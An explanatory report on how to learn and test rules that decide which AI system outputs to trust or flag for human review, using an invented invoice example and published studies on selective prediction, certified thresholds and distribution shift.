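# Testing learned rules for when to trust an AI system on later, held-out deployment data

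## What a learned trust rule is and how it is scored

A trust rule sorts an AI system's outputs into those that people can use as they are and those that somebody should check first. Organisations want such rules when an AI system produces more outputs than staff can review. To learn a rule, an analyst determines which of the system's outputs from a past period were right and looks for a pattern that separates them from the wrong ones. People then apply the rule to new outputs, which may come from different conditions. Testing the rule on later data that was not used to build it shows whether the pattern still holds.

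A *trust rule* marks each output of an AI system, called the *monitored system*, as *trusted* or *flagged*. The *deployment record* is the dated list of the system's outputs while in use, along with any checks people have made of them. A *segment* is a continuous stretch of that record, such as a month.

From here on, this report uses an invented example with made-up numbers. A company uses an AI system to read supplier invoices, and each output is one value, such as the total due. Auditors check 200 randomly chosen outputs a month for 12 months. The company learns a trust rule from the audits in months 1 to 6 and sends trusted values to payment without review.

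In *Perception, Layout, and Validation*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a trust rule they built at the Singapore bank OCBC for values that AI models extract from financial documents. They tested it on public collections of invoices and advertising order forms.

### The label

Every trust rule starts from a label that records whether an output was correct, or at least acceptable. The simplest version is in *Improving Model Safety by Targeted Error Correction* (2026), which labels each correct prediction 0 and each wrong one 1, however serious the mistake, and trains an "error detector" to predict that label.

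Someone has to define what counts as correct. Jin and colleagues count an amount as correct if it is within half a cent of the true one, and a date as correct if at least two of its numbers match, in any order. Under their written definition, 3 April 2020 read as 3 May 2020 passes. A trust rule learned from these labels cannot learn to flag that mistake, and its score will not reveal the omission because it is calculated from the same labels. The definition also has a version number, which is sensible because if a company changes the definition partway through the record, the rule's accuracy can change even if the invoices and the AI system stay the same.

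Labels cost money, so most outputs are never labeled. Banks have an advantage because they must already check samples of the items they process, including those processed automatically.

Because the label applies to individual outputs, a trust rule can be useful even when the monitored system is mediocre on average. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) describes a hypothetical model that is right half the time on a two-way choice. A user who knows which kinds of cases the model tends to get right can rely on it for those. The paper concludes that trust in a model's correctness depends on knowing the patterns that separate its correct cases from its incorrect ones, whatever its general performance, and a trust rule is an attempt to write those patterns down.

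### The forms a rule takes

The easiest form to read is an IF-THEN condition. A rule for the invoice reader might be "IF the scan is blurred AND the supplier is new, THEN flag." *Probabilistic Foundations for Metacognition via Hybrid-AI* (Shakarian, Simari and Bastian, 2025) reviews error-detection rules of this kind learned from data. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) describes a driving monitor whose learned conditions link perception errors to weather, scene and light.

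A confidence threshold is an even shorter rule. Many AI systems attach a confidence score to each output, and the rule marks an output as trusted if its score reaches some cut-off. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, gave this rule its usual notation for neural networks, a selection function that equals 1 when the confidence is at least θ and 0 otherwise. Only θ has to be learned. The score has to rank correct outputs above wrong ones, but it doesn't have to be a calibrated probability.

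The system's own score often ranks answers poorly, so the analyst fits a separate model to predict whether an answer is correct. Jin and colleagues use a set of decision trees with 34 measurements as input, including the sharpness of the print, the position of the value on the page, and whether a second AI model read the same value. The trees estimate the probability that the value is correct, and a threshold turns that probability into a decision. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, instead train a language model as the judge, using close to 10,000 graded answers from each system whose correctness it has to predict.

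The last common form is a small classifier that takes as input the monitored system's internal activations, the numbers a neural network computes on the way to its output. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) use the activations from after a language model has processed a question, but before it produces a word, to predict whether its answer will be correct. The classifier requires access to the model's internals, which a company that rents its AI system usually lacks.

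### Four outcomes and the scores they give

Whatever its form, a trust rule produces one of two verdicts on an output that is either right or wrong. That makes four possible outcomes. Suppose the invoice company keeps back 300 of the audited outputs from months 1 to 6, never uses them to build the rule, and then applies the rule to them:

| | Output right | Output wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
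| Trusted | 198 | 15 | 213 |
| Flagged | 27 | 60 | 87 |
| Total | 225 | 75 | 300 |

Four scores follow from the counts.

- *Accuracy* is the share of verdicts that were right, meaning right outputs trusted plus wrong outputs flagged: (198 + 60) / 300 = 86%.
- *Coverage* is the share of outputs that the rule marks as trusted: 213 / 300 = 71%.
- *Error among trusted outputs* is the share of trusted outputs that are in fact wrong: 15 / 213 = 7%. The literature calls it selective risk.
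- *False alarm rate* is the share of right outputs that the rule flags: 27 / 225 = 12%.

It also helps to know the share of wrong outputs that the rule catches, here 60 out of 75, or 80%.

The names above avoid an ambiguity in the original papers, where "positive" means a failure in some and a success in others. A "false positive" is therefore a needless check in one paper and a missed error in another.

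A stricter threshold usually lowers both coverage and the error rate among trusted outputs. On real invoices, the best version of Jin and colleagues' rule could approve 28.1% of values while keeping the error among them to 5%, 49.4% at a limit of 10%, and 66.5% at a limit of 20%. There is a similar tradeoff between catching errors and avoiding unjustified flags. When *Error Detection and Correction for Interpretable Mathematics in Large Language Models* (2025) applied three groups of rules instead of one to a language model's answers, the share of errors caught rose from 60.2% to 74.7%, but the share of flags that were justified fell from 76.1% to 48.8%.

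The best point on this trade-off depends on the consequences of each kind of mistake. In a bank, a wrongly approved amount is a financial or compliance error, while a needless review takes a clerk a little time, so the bank first sets a limit on the error and then accepts whatever coverage that limit allows. When each flag triggers an expensive investigation, the false alarm rate deserves more weight.

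### The "always trust" baseline

Accuracy has a well-known flaw as a score for trust rules: a rule can score high without catching any errors. Suppose a monitored system gets 950 of 1,000 outputs right. A rule that marks every output as trusted is then 95% accurate, with full coverage and a false alarm rate of zero, but it misses all 50 errors.

The rule "always trust" has an accuracy of 1 − p, where p is the share of outputs that are wrong. When errors are rare, its accuracy is therefore high even though it catches none of them. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) gives the same formula for rare events of any kind. The warning that accuracy can mislead in this way dates back at least to *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016).

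A useful rule can score lower than this baseline. Suppose a rule flags 40 of the 50 errors in the same 1,000 outputs and wrongly flags 57 of the 950 right outputs. Its accuracy is (893 + 40) / 1,000, or 93.3%, which is worse than 95%. But only 10 of the 903 trusted outputs are wrong, so the error rate among trusted outputs drops from 5% to about 1.1%.

Published checks can score close to the baseline of trusting every answer. Xiao and colleagues tested P(True), which uses the probability that a language model answers "yes" when asked whether a given response is correct. Gemma3-27B was right on 78.8% of a set of exam-style questions, and P(True) was 78.9% accurate at judging its answers. Llama3-70B was right on 78.3%, and P(True) was 79.8% accurate. Xiao and colleagues also trained a judge on a record of past answers, which P(True) does not use. The judge reached 83.6% and 82.2%, or 4.8 and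 3.9 percentage points above the baseline, compared with 0.1 and 1.5 points for P(True).

*Beyond Logprobs* (Kumar, 2026) shows the same problem with real invoices. A language model had extracted 73.4% of the test values correctly. Kumar tried two simple confidence scores, one based on the probabilities the model assigned to its own words and the other on asking the model how sure it was. With a cut-off of 0.5, both marked every value as trusted, yet both had an F1 of 0.846. F1 is a popular score that combines the share of trusted outputs that are right (here 0.734) with the share of right outputs that are trusted (here 1). So F1, computed this way round, can also be high for a rule that always trusts the model.

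*Fail-Aware and Explainable Test Oracle Prediction* (Zhao, Tanveer and Zdravkovic, 2026) examines SEER, a learned judge that predicts whether a software test will pass or fail. SEER judges code, so it is only an analogue of a trust rule. On unfamiliar projects it was 86.72% accurate but caught only 2.95% of the failures. Only 9.1% of the cases were failures, so predicting "pass" every time would have been 90.9% accurate.

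Two further scores help to expose an empty rule. *Balanced accuracy* averages the share of right outputs that the rule trusts and the share of wrong outputs that it flags. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) reports it because its robot trials had unequal numbers of successes and failures. "Always trust" gets 50% on any monitored system that makes both right and wrong outputs, and the invoice rule gets (88% + 80%) / 2 = 84%. *AUROC* evaluates the confidence score before anyone picks a cut-off. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right output has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. P(True) on Llama3-70B had an AUROC of 0.584, against 0.849 for the trained judge, which is far wider than the difference in their accuracies. AUROC measures only how well the score ranks outputs, not whether the chosen threshold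 is any good.

The baseline also moves when the monitored system changes. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) trained linear classifiers on the activations of GPT-OSS-20B to predict its success on mathematics problems. When the model's reasoning effort was raised from low to high, its success rate rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, but the classifiers' AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A small neural network reached 0.76 at high effort, so much of the signal was still present but harder for a linear classifier to use. The accuracy of the "always trust" baseline would have risen by more than five points over the same change. Anyone tracking a rule's accuracy from month to month therefore also needs each month's baseline.

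### Two gaps in the invoice example

The invoice reader is right on 75% of its outputs, so "always trust" scores 75%, and a rule with 86% accuracy adds something. But 86% is not the number that the company saw first. Months 1 to 6 supplied 1,200 audited outputs. The company used 900 of them to find the rule and set its parameters, and on those the rule was 91% accurate. It then made the rule a *frozen rule*, with no further changes to conditions or thresholds, and tested it on data that had played no part in building it:

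| Data | Audited outputs | Accuracy of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, months 1 to 6 | 900 | 91% |
| Same-period held-out set, months 1 to 6 | 300 | 86% |
| Later held-out segments, months 10 to 12 | 600 | 80% |

Accuracy falls by 11 points from top to bottom, but only part of that fall can be due to the rule ageing. The first 5 points, from 91% to 86%, are the *same-period gap*. The training data and the held-out set come from the same months, suppliers and version of the AI system, so the passage of time cannot explain this gap. It usually arises because the rule has fitted accidents of the 900 outputs used to build it. The remedies are a simpler rule, fewer candidate conditions to choose from, or more audited outputs.

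The fall from 86% to 80% is the *later-period gap*, 6 points. Here the rule has met fresh cases on both sides of the comparison, and what differs is the period. New suppliers may have arrived, the AI system may have had an update, or the auditors may have changed their standard. More audits of months 1 to 6 would do little about any of that. The company would have to find out what changed and perhaps learn the rule again from recent months. (Chance plays some part in both gaps. With 300 outputs, the 86% is uncertain by about 4 points either way.)

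A company that compares only 91% with 80% will attribute the whole 11-point drop to the passage of time. It will then relearn the rule by the same method on newer data and probably get another 5-point gap like the one between 91% and 86%. If it instead tests only on held-out cases from months 1 to 6, it will expect 86% on later cases and get 80%.

The same-period gap can be small when there is little to fit. Geifman and El-Yaniv used about 5,000 images to set a single threshold, aiming to keep the error among trusted outputs at or below 1%. The error was 0.79% on those images and 0.92% on about 5,000 held-out ones. The held-out error was higher than the error on the threshold-setting images for five of the six targets they tested on that image collection. Both sets of images came from a random split of one collection, so the experiment could not measure a later-period gap.

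Accuracy alone also doesn't show which kind of mistake caused the 6-point drop. Suppose the invoice reader is still right 75% of the time in months 10 to 12. If the rule's false alarm rate has stayed at 12%, then 80% accuracy means that the rule now misses 66 of the 150 wrong values. The error rate among trusted outputs has doubled from 7% to 14%, and the company is paying more wrong amounts. If the rule instead still catches 80% of the errors, then 80% accuracy means that the false alarm rate has risen to 20%, and clerks are checking more invoices unnecessarily. The error rate among trusted outputs is then about 8%.

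## Theory: why a rule looks too good on the data it was learned from

The invoice rule's same-period gap of 5 points probably comes from how the company chose the rule. The company scored many candidate rules on the 900 training outputs and kept the one with the highest score. A rule's score depends partly on how good the rule is and partly on how well it happens to fit those 900 outputs. Choosing the highest score favours both quality and chance fit, but only quality carries over to new cases.

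### A rule search, step by step

Error detection and correction rules are a convenient example because the whole search for them can be written in a few lines. Xi, Scaria and colleagues (2023), in *Rule-Based Error Detection and Correction to Operationalize Movement Trajectory Classification*, designed them for neural networks that use a GPS track to classify a traveller as walking, cycling, driving or using a bus or train. The rules are added to a trained network and don't require access to its internals.

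The analyst first lists *conditions* that might accompany errors. Xi and colleagues trained an extra yes/no classifier for each mode of travel and used its answer as a condition. They also added a condition for speeds above a limit taken from the training data. The search then builds one detection rule per mode. For buses, the rule has the form "IF the network outputs 'bus' AND at least one of the selected conditions holds, THEN the output is an error."

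Two measures pull against each other here. *Precision* is the share of "bus" outputs that are right, so once the rule has removed its flagged outputs, precision is one minus the error among trusted outputs. *Recall* is the share of real bus trips that come out as "bus". Flagging a wrong "bus" raises precision, and flagging a right one costs recall. The search tries to raise precision as far as it can while recall falls by no more than a limit, ε, which the analyst sets:

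1. Start with a rule that has no conditions.
2. For each unused condition, count the correct "bus" outputs that the rule would flag with that condition added. Drop the condition for now if the count is over the limit. The limit works out at ε times the number of real bus trips, so with 1,000 real trips and ε = 0.05, the rule may flag up to 50 correct outputs.
3. Of the conditions that remain, add the one that brings the number of caught errors highest.
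4. Repeat until no unused condition fits within the limit.

This is a greedy search, which never revises an earlier choice. Xi and colleagues justify it by proving that both the gain and the cost have diminishing returns, meaning that a condition adds less to each when the rule already has many conditions. Greedy searches have known approximation guarantees for problems of this kind.

Shakarian and colleagues later worked out exactly when a condition helps. Let s be the share of "bus" outputs that meet the condition, c the share of those that are wrong, and P the precision beforehand. Flagging them changes precision by

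s / (1 − s) × (c − (1 − P)).

Precision therefore rises only if c is higher than 1 − P, the original error rate of "bus" outputs. For example, if 20% of "bus" outputs are wrong, more than 20% of those a condition selects must be wrong. Recall falls by (1 − c) × s × R / P, where R is the original recall.

Those formulas hold for true probabilities, but the search has only counts from one dataset. The invoice reader gets 25% of its values wrong. Suppose a condition unrelated to errors, such as the invoice being dated the 17th, holds for 20 of the 900 training outputs. On average, 5 of those 20 will be wrong, so flagging them gains nothing. But the count varies by chance, and for about 1.4% of such conditions it will be 10 or more. A company that tries 200 useless conditions of this size can expect about three of them to show an error rate of at least 50%, twice the true rate.

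Luck also helps such a condition at two points in the search. If one more of its 20 values happens to be wrong, one fewer is right, so the condition catches more errors and uses up less of the limit on lost recall. The published procedure doesn't check whether a condition's advantage is bigger than chance would produce, and it keeps adding conditions until no more fit.

The correction step of the method tries to fix flagged outputs by relabelling them. A trust rule does not need this step, which is harder than detection because a condition may show that "bus" is probably wrong without showing which label is right. Shakarian and colleagues prove that relabelling flagged trips as "drive" can raise the precision of "drive" only if the share of those trips that really are drives is higher than the network's existing precision for that label. Using detection and correction together, Xi and colleagues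 raised the accuracy of the strongest published network from 74.7% to 76.0%. A variant of that network gained about as much, and a third network gained nothing.

Their detection rules did better on test data than the argument about luck might suggest. Between 98.7% and 99.9% of the flags were justified, depending on the network, and the rules caught 78% to 98% of the errors. On test data that resembled the training data, recall never fell by more than ε. Xi and colleagues also kept the training and test tracks from overlapping. Earlier work had allowed pieces of one journey into both sets, which hides the gap between training and test performance. The most likely reason for the good result is that they searched over only a handful of conditions, which left little chance of choosing a rule that fit the training data by luck.

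### How much luck a search collects

Suppose a company has 1,000 candidate rules, all truly 70% accurate, and scores each on 100 cases, with the scores independent across rules. One rule's score has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or 4.6 points, so most rules will score between 65% and 75%. But each rule also has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting 84 or more cases right, so the company should expect about one of the 1,000 to score that high.

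The usual normal approximation puts the best candidate's expected score at 85% (the exact figure is nearer 84%), about 3.2 standard errors above its true accuracy. On fresh cases that rule will be 70% accurate, like all the others. The company would see a same-period gap of about 15 points even though nothing had changed and no candidate was better than any other.

The same approximation shows how the best score depends on the size of the search and the number of cases:

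| Candidates, all truly 70% accurate | Expected best score on 100 cases | Expected best score on 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 10 | 77% | 72% |
| 100 | 81% | 74% |
| 1,000 | 85% | 75% |

Most of the gap between a rule's score on the data used to choose it and its score on new data comes from the first few candidates tried. Choosing the best of ten candidates on 100 cases is enough to produce a 7-point gap, and a person adjusting a rule by hand can easily try ten versions in an afternoon.

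Real searches are usually kinder than this. Candidates overlap, so 1,000 of them may behave like a few dozen independent ones, and some are better than others, so part of the winner's lead is real. A bound that allows for any mixture of candidates comes from two standard steps. Hoeffding's inequality gives a single rule, fixed in advance, a chance of at most e^(−2nt²) of scoring more than t above its true accuracy on n independent cases. With M candidates, the chance that at least one of them does so is at most M times as large. Setting that total equal to a failure probability d and solving for t gives

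t = √( (ln M + ln(1/d)) / (2n) ).

With probability at least 1 − d, no candidate, including the one the search picks, scores more than t above its true accuracy. For M = 1,000, n = 200 and d = 0.05, t is about 16 points. A rule that wins such a search with a score of 91% could have a true accuracy of 75%, which for the invoice reader is no better than trusting every output. With the 900 outputs the company used, t is 7.4 points, so searching 1,000 candidates could account for its 5-point gap.

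The number of candidates, M, affects t only through its logarithm. Going from a thousand candidates to a million raises t from 15.7 to 20.5 points at n = 200, and quadrupling the number of cases would halve t. M has to count every rule the search could have chosen, including those the analyst tried and dropped. The candidates must also be fixed before anyone looks at the data. If someone thinks of a condition after reading through the failures, it doesn't come from a fixed list whose length could be used as M. The formula also assumes that the n cases are independent, so 200 invoices from five suppliers count as fewer than 200 independent cases.

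### Two things that make the gap larger

One is a shortage of recorded failures. The 900 audits of the invoice reader contain about 225 errors, but if it were wrong on only 1% of values, they would contain 9. The rule's accuracy would still look precise because it is calculated from all 900 outputs, but the share of errors that the rule catches would depend on those 9 alone. A condition that happened to cover 3 of them would seem to catch a third of all errors. For this score, n in the bound is the number of errors. Even with 45 errors and 1,000 candidates, t is 33 points.

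The gap also grows when the trust labels come from data on which the monitored system was itself trained. Suppose a system is right on 99% of its training invoices and 90% of new ones. A record made from the training invoices has a tenth as many errors as one made from the same number of new invoices, and those errors are a poor guide to the ones the system will make on new invoices. Many will be odd cases, such as illegible scans or mistakes in the answer key, because the system has already learned the ordinary ones. The system will also tend to report higher confidence on invoices it has seen, and a confidence threshold that looks safe on those may be much too low for new ones. Xi and colleagues learned their detection rules from the network's own training data, although their method allows any data with known answers.

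*Trust-Aware Predictive Emissions Monitoring for Gas Turbine Fleets with Limited Labelled Data* (Potts, Hackney and colleagues, 2026) partly avoids the problem. Its network estimates a turbine's nitrogen oxide emissions and outputs a confidence between 0 and 1. In training, the target for that confidence is exp(−e/5), where e is the size of the network's error on the same training case. The better the network fits its training data, the closer the targets get to 1. Potts and colleagues therefore feed the confidence, with three other signals, into a second model instead of using it directly as the trust score. The second model learns from a separate validation set to predict the size of the error.

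That gives the second model more realistic errors to learn from. But Potts and colleagues then set the cut-offs between trust levels using the second model's predictions for the same validation cases, so those predictions may again be more accurate than they would be on new data. All the measured emissions come from one of the 57 turbines, so the trust score cannot be checked directly for the other 56.

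If the analyst controls the training, an easier fix is to split the training data into, say, five parts and predict each part with a model trained only on the other four. Every case then has a prediction from a model that was not trained on it, and the analyst can use those predictions to learn how confidence relates to error. Yu, Collaco and colleagues (2026) calibrated their confidence scores this way in *Governing Clinical AI Deployment*.

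### Testing every candidate at once

The simplest way to deal with the search is to hold out some cases, choose one rule using the others, and score that rule once on the held-out cases. Only one rule is scored on them, so M is 1, and for 200 cases the bound falls from 16 points to 9. The held-out cases can be used this way only once, because a company that chooses another rule after a poor score has begun a new search on them.

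Often the company would also like to use those cases to help make the choice, for instance to set a threshold. Learn then Test (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2025) allows this by treating the choice as many hypothesis tests. The analyst learns a model or score on one set of data and lists candidate settings. The analyst then uses a second, labelled set to test each candidate against the assumption that its error is above the limit. A candidate passes only if its results would be very unlikely under that assumption. The tests are strict enough to keep the chance of passing even one candidate whose error is above the limit below a chosen level, such as 5%. Because that level covers the whole list, the analyst can pick any candidate that passed, and will normally take the one with the highest coverage.

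Each candidate must meet a stricter standard as the list gets longer. Suppose the limit is 10% error among trusted outputs, the allowed chance of wrongly passing any candidate is 5%, and each candidate has 200 trusted outputs with known answers. A single candidate passes with up to 12 errors. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the 5% equally among the candidates, so each may have at most 8 errors if there are 26 candidates and at most 5 if there are 1,000.

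Yu and colleagues applied a procedure of this type to a trust rule for hospital predictions. The monitored system was a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, which predicted whether an intensive care patient would stay longer than 72 hours. The default trust rule computes a weighted sum of the model's confidence, a score for the quality of its explanation and a score for agreement with guidelines, and releases the prediction if the sum is high enough. An earlier search had chosen these weights using placeholder error rates instead of real outcomes. When Yu and colleagues compared 231 sets of weights against real outcomes, the best-performing set put all the weight on confidence.

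The model was wrong on 22.2% of 1,000 held-out patients. The default gate released 76.5% of the model's predictions, and 18.4% of those were wrong. The error rate was therefore somewhat lower among released predictions, but the gate still released 141 of the 222 errors, and nothing in its design limited that number.

For the certified version, Yu and colleagues used confidence alone and listed 26 thresholds in advance, from 0.50 to 1.00. They split the 1,000 patients at random into two halves and tested the thresholds on one half with a Bonferroni correction. They then applied the lowest passing threshold to the other half, and repeated the whole procedure 1,000 times.

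| Rule | Average share of predictions released | Splits in which no threshold passed |
|---|---|---|
| Default gate, no error limit | 76.5% | does not apply |
| Certified for 20% error | 15.0% | 49.9% |
| Certified for 15% error | 0.7% | 94.6% |
| Certified for 10% error | about 0% | 99.9% |

At the 10% limit, a threshold passed in only one of 1,000 splits, partly because the test is conservative. With 26 candidate thresholds, each needs at least 60 trusted predictions to pass at 10%, even if none are wrong. A single candidate would need 29. The error on the second half exceeded the limit in at most 0.8% of splits, although the procedure allowed 5%. Yu and colleagues expect that larger calibration samples would let more thresholds pass.

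Most of the difference, though, comes from the model. For models that predict deaths in hospital, the same procedure certified a 10% error limit while releasing 86% to 97% of predictions. Those models make fewer mistakes when they are confident. A hospital that looked only at the default gate's 76.5% coverage would not learn that only one kind of model could meet a 10% limit.

### What the expert checks cost

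Companies rarely have thousands of checked outputs. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, therefore ask how many answers experts would have to check before an AI system may release any on its own. In their setting, one model writes an answer and a second model, the verifier, scores it between 0 and 1. If the score is too low, the first model revises its answer. A release rule consists of a minimum score and a maximum number of rounds. Answers that pass within the allowed rounds are released, and the rest go to a person.

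Before deployment, the system works through a set of pilot tasks. Each task gets one of the minimum scores at random, and an expert checks the first answer that reaches it. One check can count towards several rules. If an answer reaches its minimum score in round 3, every rule with that minimum score and a limit of at least three rounds would have released the same answer. The check doesn't count towards rules with a different minimum score, because that score might have led to a different answer.

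Cho and Sun then test all the release rules together using Holm's method, which starts as strict as Bonferroni and loosens a little each time a rule passes. They reserve a third of the allowed error probability for the rules that use every round, since those release the most. Among the rules that pass, they choose the one with the highest estimated coverage. If none passes, every task goes to a person. They prove that, with the chosen probability, the selected rule keeps its error among released answers within the limit, even though they used the same checks to approve the rules and to choose between them.

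They tried this on 8,495 questions about financial reports, with known answers standing in for the experts. The 30 release rules combined three minimum scores with up to ten rounds. The error limit was 5%, with at most a 10% chance of choosing a rule that exceeded it. After 1,000 checks, no rule passed in 27 of 30 repetitions, and average coverage on 1,000 held-out questions was 2.5%. After 5,000 checks, average coverage was 24.2%. In both cases, about 1.2% of the released answers were wrong.

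A simpler rule released an answer once the verifier had scored it at least 0.95 five times in a row. Its coverage was much higher, at 76.9%, but 5.72% of the answers it released were wrong, just over the limit. Nobody could have known from the verifier's scores alone that the rule would exceed the limit.

Five thousand checks is a lot for a rule that covers a quarter of the questions. The rule usually chosen required a perfect verifier score, which few answers reach, so probably no more than one check in eight went to an answer it would have released. The number of checks needed also rises steeply as a rule's true error approaches the limit. In simulations with a 10% limit, 600 checks were enough for a rule whose error was 5 percentage points below the limit, but a rule 1 point below needed 16,300. Cho and Sun prove that, for any method, the number of checks needed grows with the inverse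 square of the distance to the limit.

So a rule can fail the test even when its error rate is below the limit. On a harder subset of the questions, the perfect-score rule was wrong on 1.48% of the answers it released, but with 800 checks it never passed at the 5% limit. At a 10% limit, it passed in 22 of 30 repetitions.

### Learning and calibrating on the same cases

All of these remedies set labelled cases aside for testing, which is a problem when labelled cases are scarce. *Learn then Bet* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had 180 runs of a coding agent to learn from, of which only 34 had succeeded. The rule was meant to stop runs that would fail, so a false alarm meant stopping a run that would have succeeded. Setting aside half of the runs would have left about 17 successes for testing. Even if the rule stopped none of those 17, its false alarm rate could be certified only to be below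 about 16%, at 95% confidence. If it stopped none of 34, the limit would be about 8%.

Chen and colleagues therefore use all 180 runs both to learn the rule and to calibrate it. The rule is a *monitor* that either fires or doesn't at each step of a run. It combines simple conditions, such as "at least 8 repeated failed actions in the last 50 steps", with ANDs and ORs. They search for a combination that fires on a large share of the steps in failing runs and a small share in successful ones.

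In use, the monitor's signals work like a series of bets that the run is failing. The stake starts at 1. With the settings Chen and colleagues learned, each step on which the monitor fires multiplies the stake by about 1.07, and each silent step multiplies it by about 0.77. The run stops if the stake reaches 100, which takes 73 steps even if the monitor fires on every one, so a few odd signals can't stop a run.

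The bound from the 1,000-candidate example would be no use here. The search could choose from 5,356 conditions, with up to eight conditions in a rule and up to eight rules in a monitor, so the number of possible monitors has nearly 200 digits. Many of them are near copies of each other, but with that number and 180 runs, the formula gives a t of more than 100 points.

The theorem behind Learn then Bet relies on two assumptions instead of a count of candidates. The first is *exchangeability*: the order of the cases carries no information, so future cases statistically resemble past ones. Chen and colleagues need this to hold separately for successful and for failing runs. The second is *stability*, which means that swapping a few training runs for others like them should hardly change the share of steps on which the learned monitor fires, for nearly all runs. The monitor's conditions may change,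 as long as it behaves much the same. A search that has picked up accidental patterns in its training data would tend to fail this requirement, because other runs would contain different accidental patterns.

Under those assumptions, the theorem gives a limit on false alarms that holds with high probability over the choice of training runs. The limit has two parts. The first covers the learning and is the share of successful training runs that the search was allowed to get wrong, plus allowances for instability and small samples. The second covers the betting and shrinks when a run must reach a higher stake before it stops. A similar limit applies to the chance of missing a run that will fail. Chen and colleagues checked the proofs in Lean, a proof-checking language.

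They tested the method on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software problems, using 180 chosen at random for learning and the other 120 for evaluation.

| | Learning runs | Evaluation runs |
|---|---|---|
| Failing runs stopped | 46 of 146 (31.5%) | 29 of 98 (29.6%) |
| Successful runs stopped | 1 of 34 (2.9%) | 3 of 22 (13.6%) |
| Tokens saved (units of text the model processes) | 38.8% | 34.5% |

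The monitor saved about a third of the computation, and its ability to catch failures carried over almost unchanged. But the runs it let continue still can't be trusted, since 21.6% of those 88 evaluation runs succeeded, compared with 18.3% of all 120.

The false alarm rate is harder to judge because it comes from only three false alarms among 22 successful runs. Chen and colleagues allowed 10% for the learning and 1% for the betting, for a total limit of 11% in the ideal case. The observed rate of 13.64% is above that limit and more than four times the rate on the learning runs. But two or three false alarms would be normal at a true rate of 11%, and three are compatible with any true rate from about 3% to 35%.

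The result doesn't contradict the theorem either, because the theorem doesn't guarantee a rate as low as 11% for so few runs. With 34 successful runs and 95% confidence, the paper's simplified formula gives a limit no lower than about 36%, even if the monitor is perfectly stable. Chen and colleagues don't estimate how stable it was. Their experiment shows that one can learn a useful stopping rule without setting aside data for calibration, but it can't show that the rule controls the false alarm rate. A company with plenty of labelled cases would do better to hold some out for testing, since a separate test needs no assumption about stability.

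Unlike a simple bound, the theorem allows runs to depend on each other and the share of runs that fail to change. It does not allow any systematic change in what successful or failing runs look like, and it requires the list of conditions to be fixed before the search sees the training runs. Yu and colleagues' certified threshold also requires future patients to be exchangeable with past ones, and Cho and Sun assume that new tasks come from the same source as the pilot tasks and that both models stay the same. Guarantees of this kind have failed on new items. All three studies calibrated and tested the guaranteed rule on random parts of the same set of cases, so none of these tests could measure a gap on data from a later period.

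## Theory: why a sound rule can fail in later periods

The invoice rule's accuracy fell from 86% on held-out outputs from months 1 to 6 to 80% on outputs from months 10 to 12. To see what might have changed, let X stand for everything the rule can use about an output, such as the scan quality, the supplier and the confidence score. Let E be 1 if the output is wrong and 0 if it is right. Each period has a joint distribution P(X, E), which gives the probability of every combination and splits in two ways:

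- P(X) × P(E | X): how common each kind of output is, times how often that kind is wrong.
- P(E) × P(X | E): how common errors are, times what wrong and right outputs look like.

Any of these parts can change over time, and exchangeability assumes that none of them does.

### The mix of inputs changes

In *covariate shift*, P(X) changes while P(E | X) stays the same. Suppose three quarters of the invoices in months 1 to 6 are clean PDFs and the rest are phone photos. The rule is 92% accurate on PDFs and 68% accurate on photos, so its overall accuracy is 86%. If new suppliers bring the share of photos up to half, overall accuracy drops to 80%, even though the rule is as accurate as before on each type of invoice.

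### The monitored system's error rate changes

In *label shift*, P(E) changes while P(X | E) stays the same. There are more errors, but they look like the old ones. An overloaded server could cause something close to this by making the invoice reader fail more often on the same kinds of invoice as before. The rule's decisions depend only on X, so it still catches the same share of errors and passes the same share of correct outputs.

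Take a rule that catches 80% of errors and passes 90% of right outputs, and suppose the system's error rate rises from 20% to 40%. For every 1,000 outputs:

| | 20% of outputs wrong | 40% of outputs wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right and trusted | 720 | 540 |
| Right and flagged | 80 | 60 |
| Wrong and trusted | 40 | 80 |
| Wrong and flagged | 160 | 320 |
| Accuracy of the rule | 880 / 1,000 = 88% | 860 / 1,000 = 86% |
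| Coverage | 76% | 62% |
| Error among trusted outputs | 40 / 760 = 5.3% | 80 / 620 = 12.9% |

Accuracy can hardly move even when trusted outputs become much less reliable, because it averages two rates that are close together: the share of errors the rule catches and the share of right outputs it passes. If those rates are 80% and 90%, and p is the share of outputs that are wrong, accuracy is 0.8p + 0.9(1 − p), or 0.9 − 0.1p, so a 20-point rise in p lowers accuracy by only 2 points. For a rule that catches 90% of errors and passes 80% of right outputs, a rise in p from 20% to 40% would increase accuracy from 82% to 84%, while error among trusted outputs rose from 3.0% to 7.7%. Balanced accuracy would not change for either rule.

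The rule is still useful. Over the same change, the accuracy of "always trust" falls from 80% to 60%, so the rule's lead over it grows from 8 points to 26. But people who got used to a 5% error rate among trusted values now get 13%.

Choi (2026), in *Conformal Selection under Prevalence Shift*, works out how severe this problem can be for methods that select promising molecules for laboratory tests. These methods use ordinary predictive models, but selecting a molecule that fails is much like trusting an output that is wrong. One common method sets a cut-off for each new batch so that an estimated 10% of its selections are bad, based on the share of bad molecules in the old data. If that share was 20% in the old data and is 80% in the new batch, the actual share of bad selections can approach four times the estimate, or 40%.

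### The link between the rule's conditions and errors changes

In *concept drift*, P(E | X) changes, so outputs with the same X are wrong more or less often than before. As a result, a pattern that was real in the training months can be absent later.

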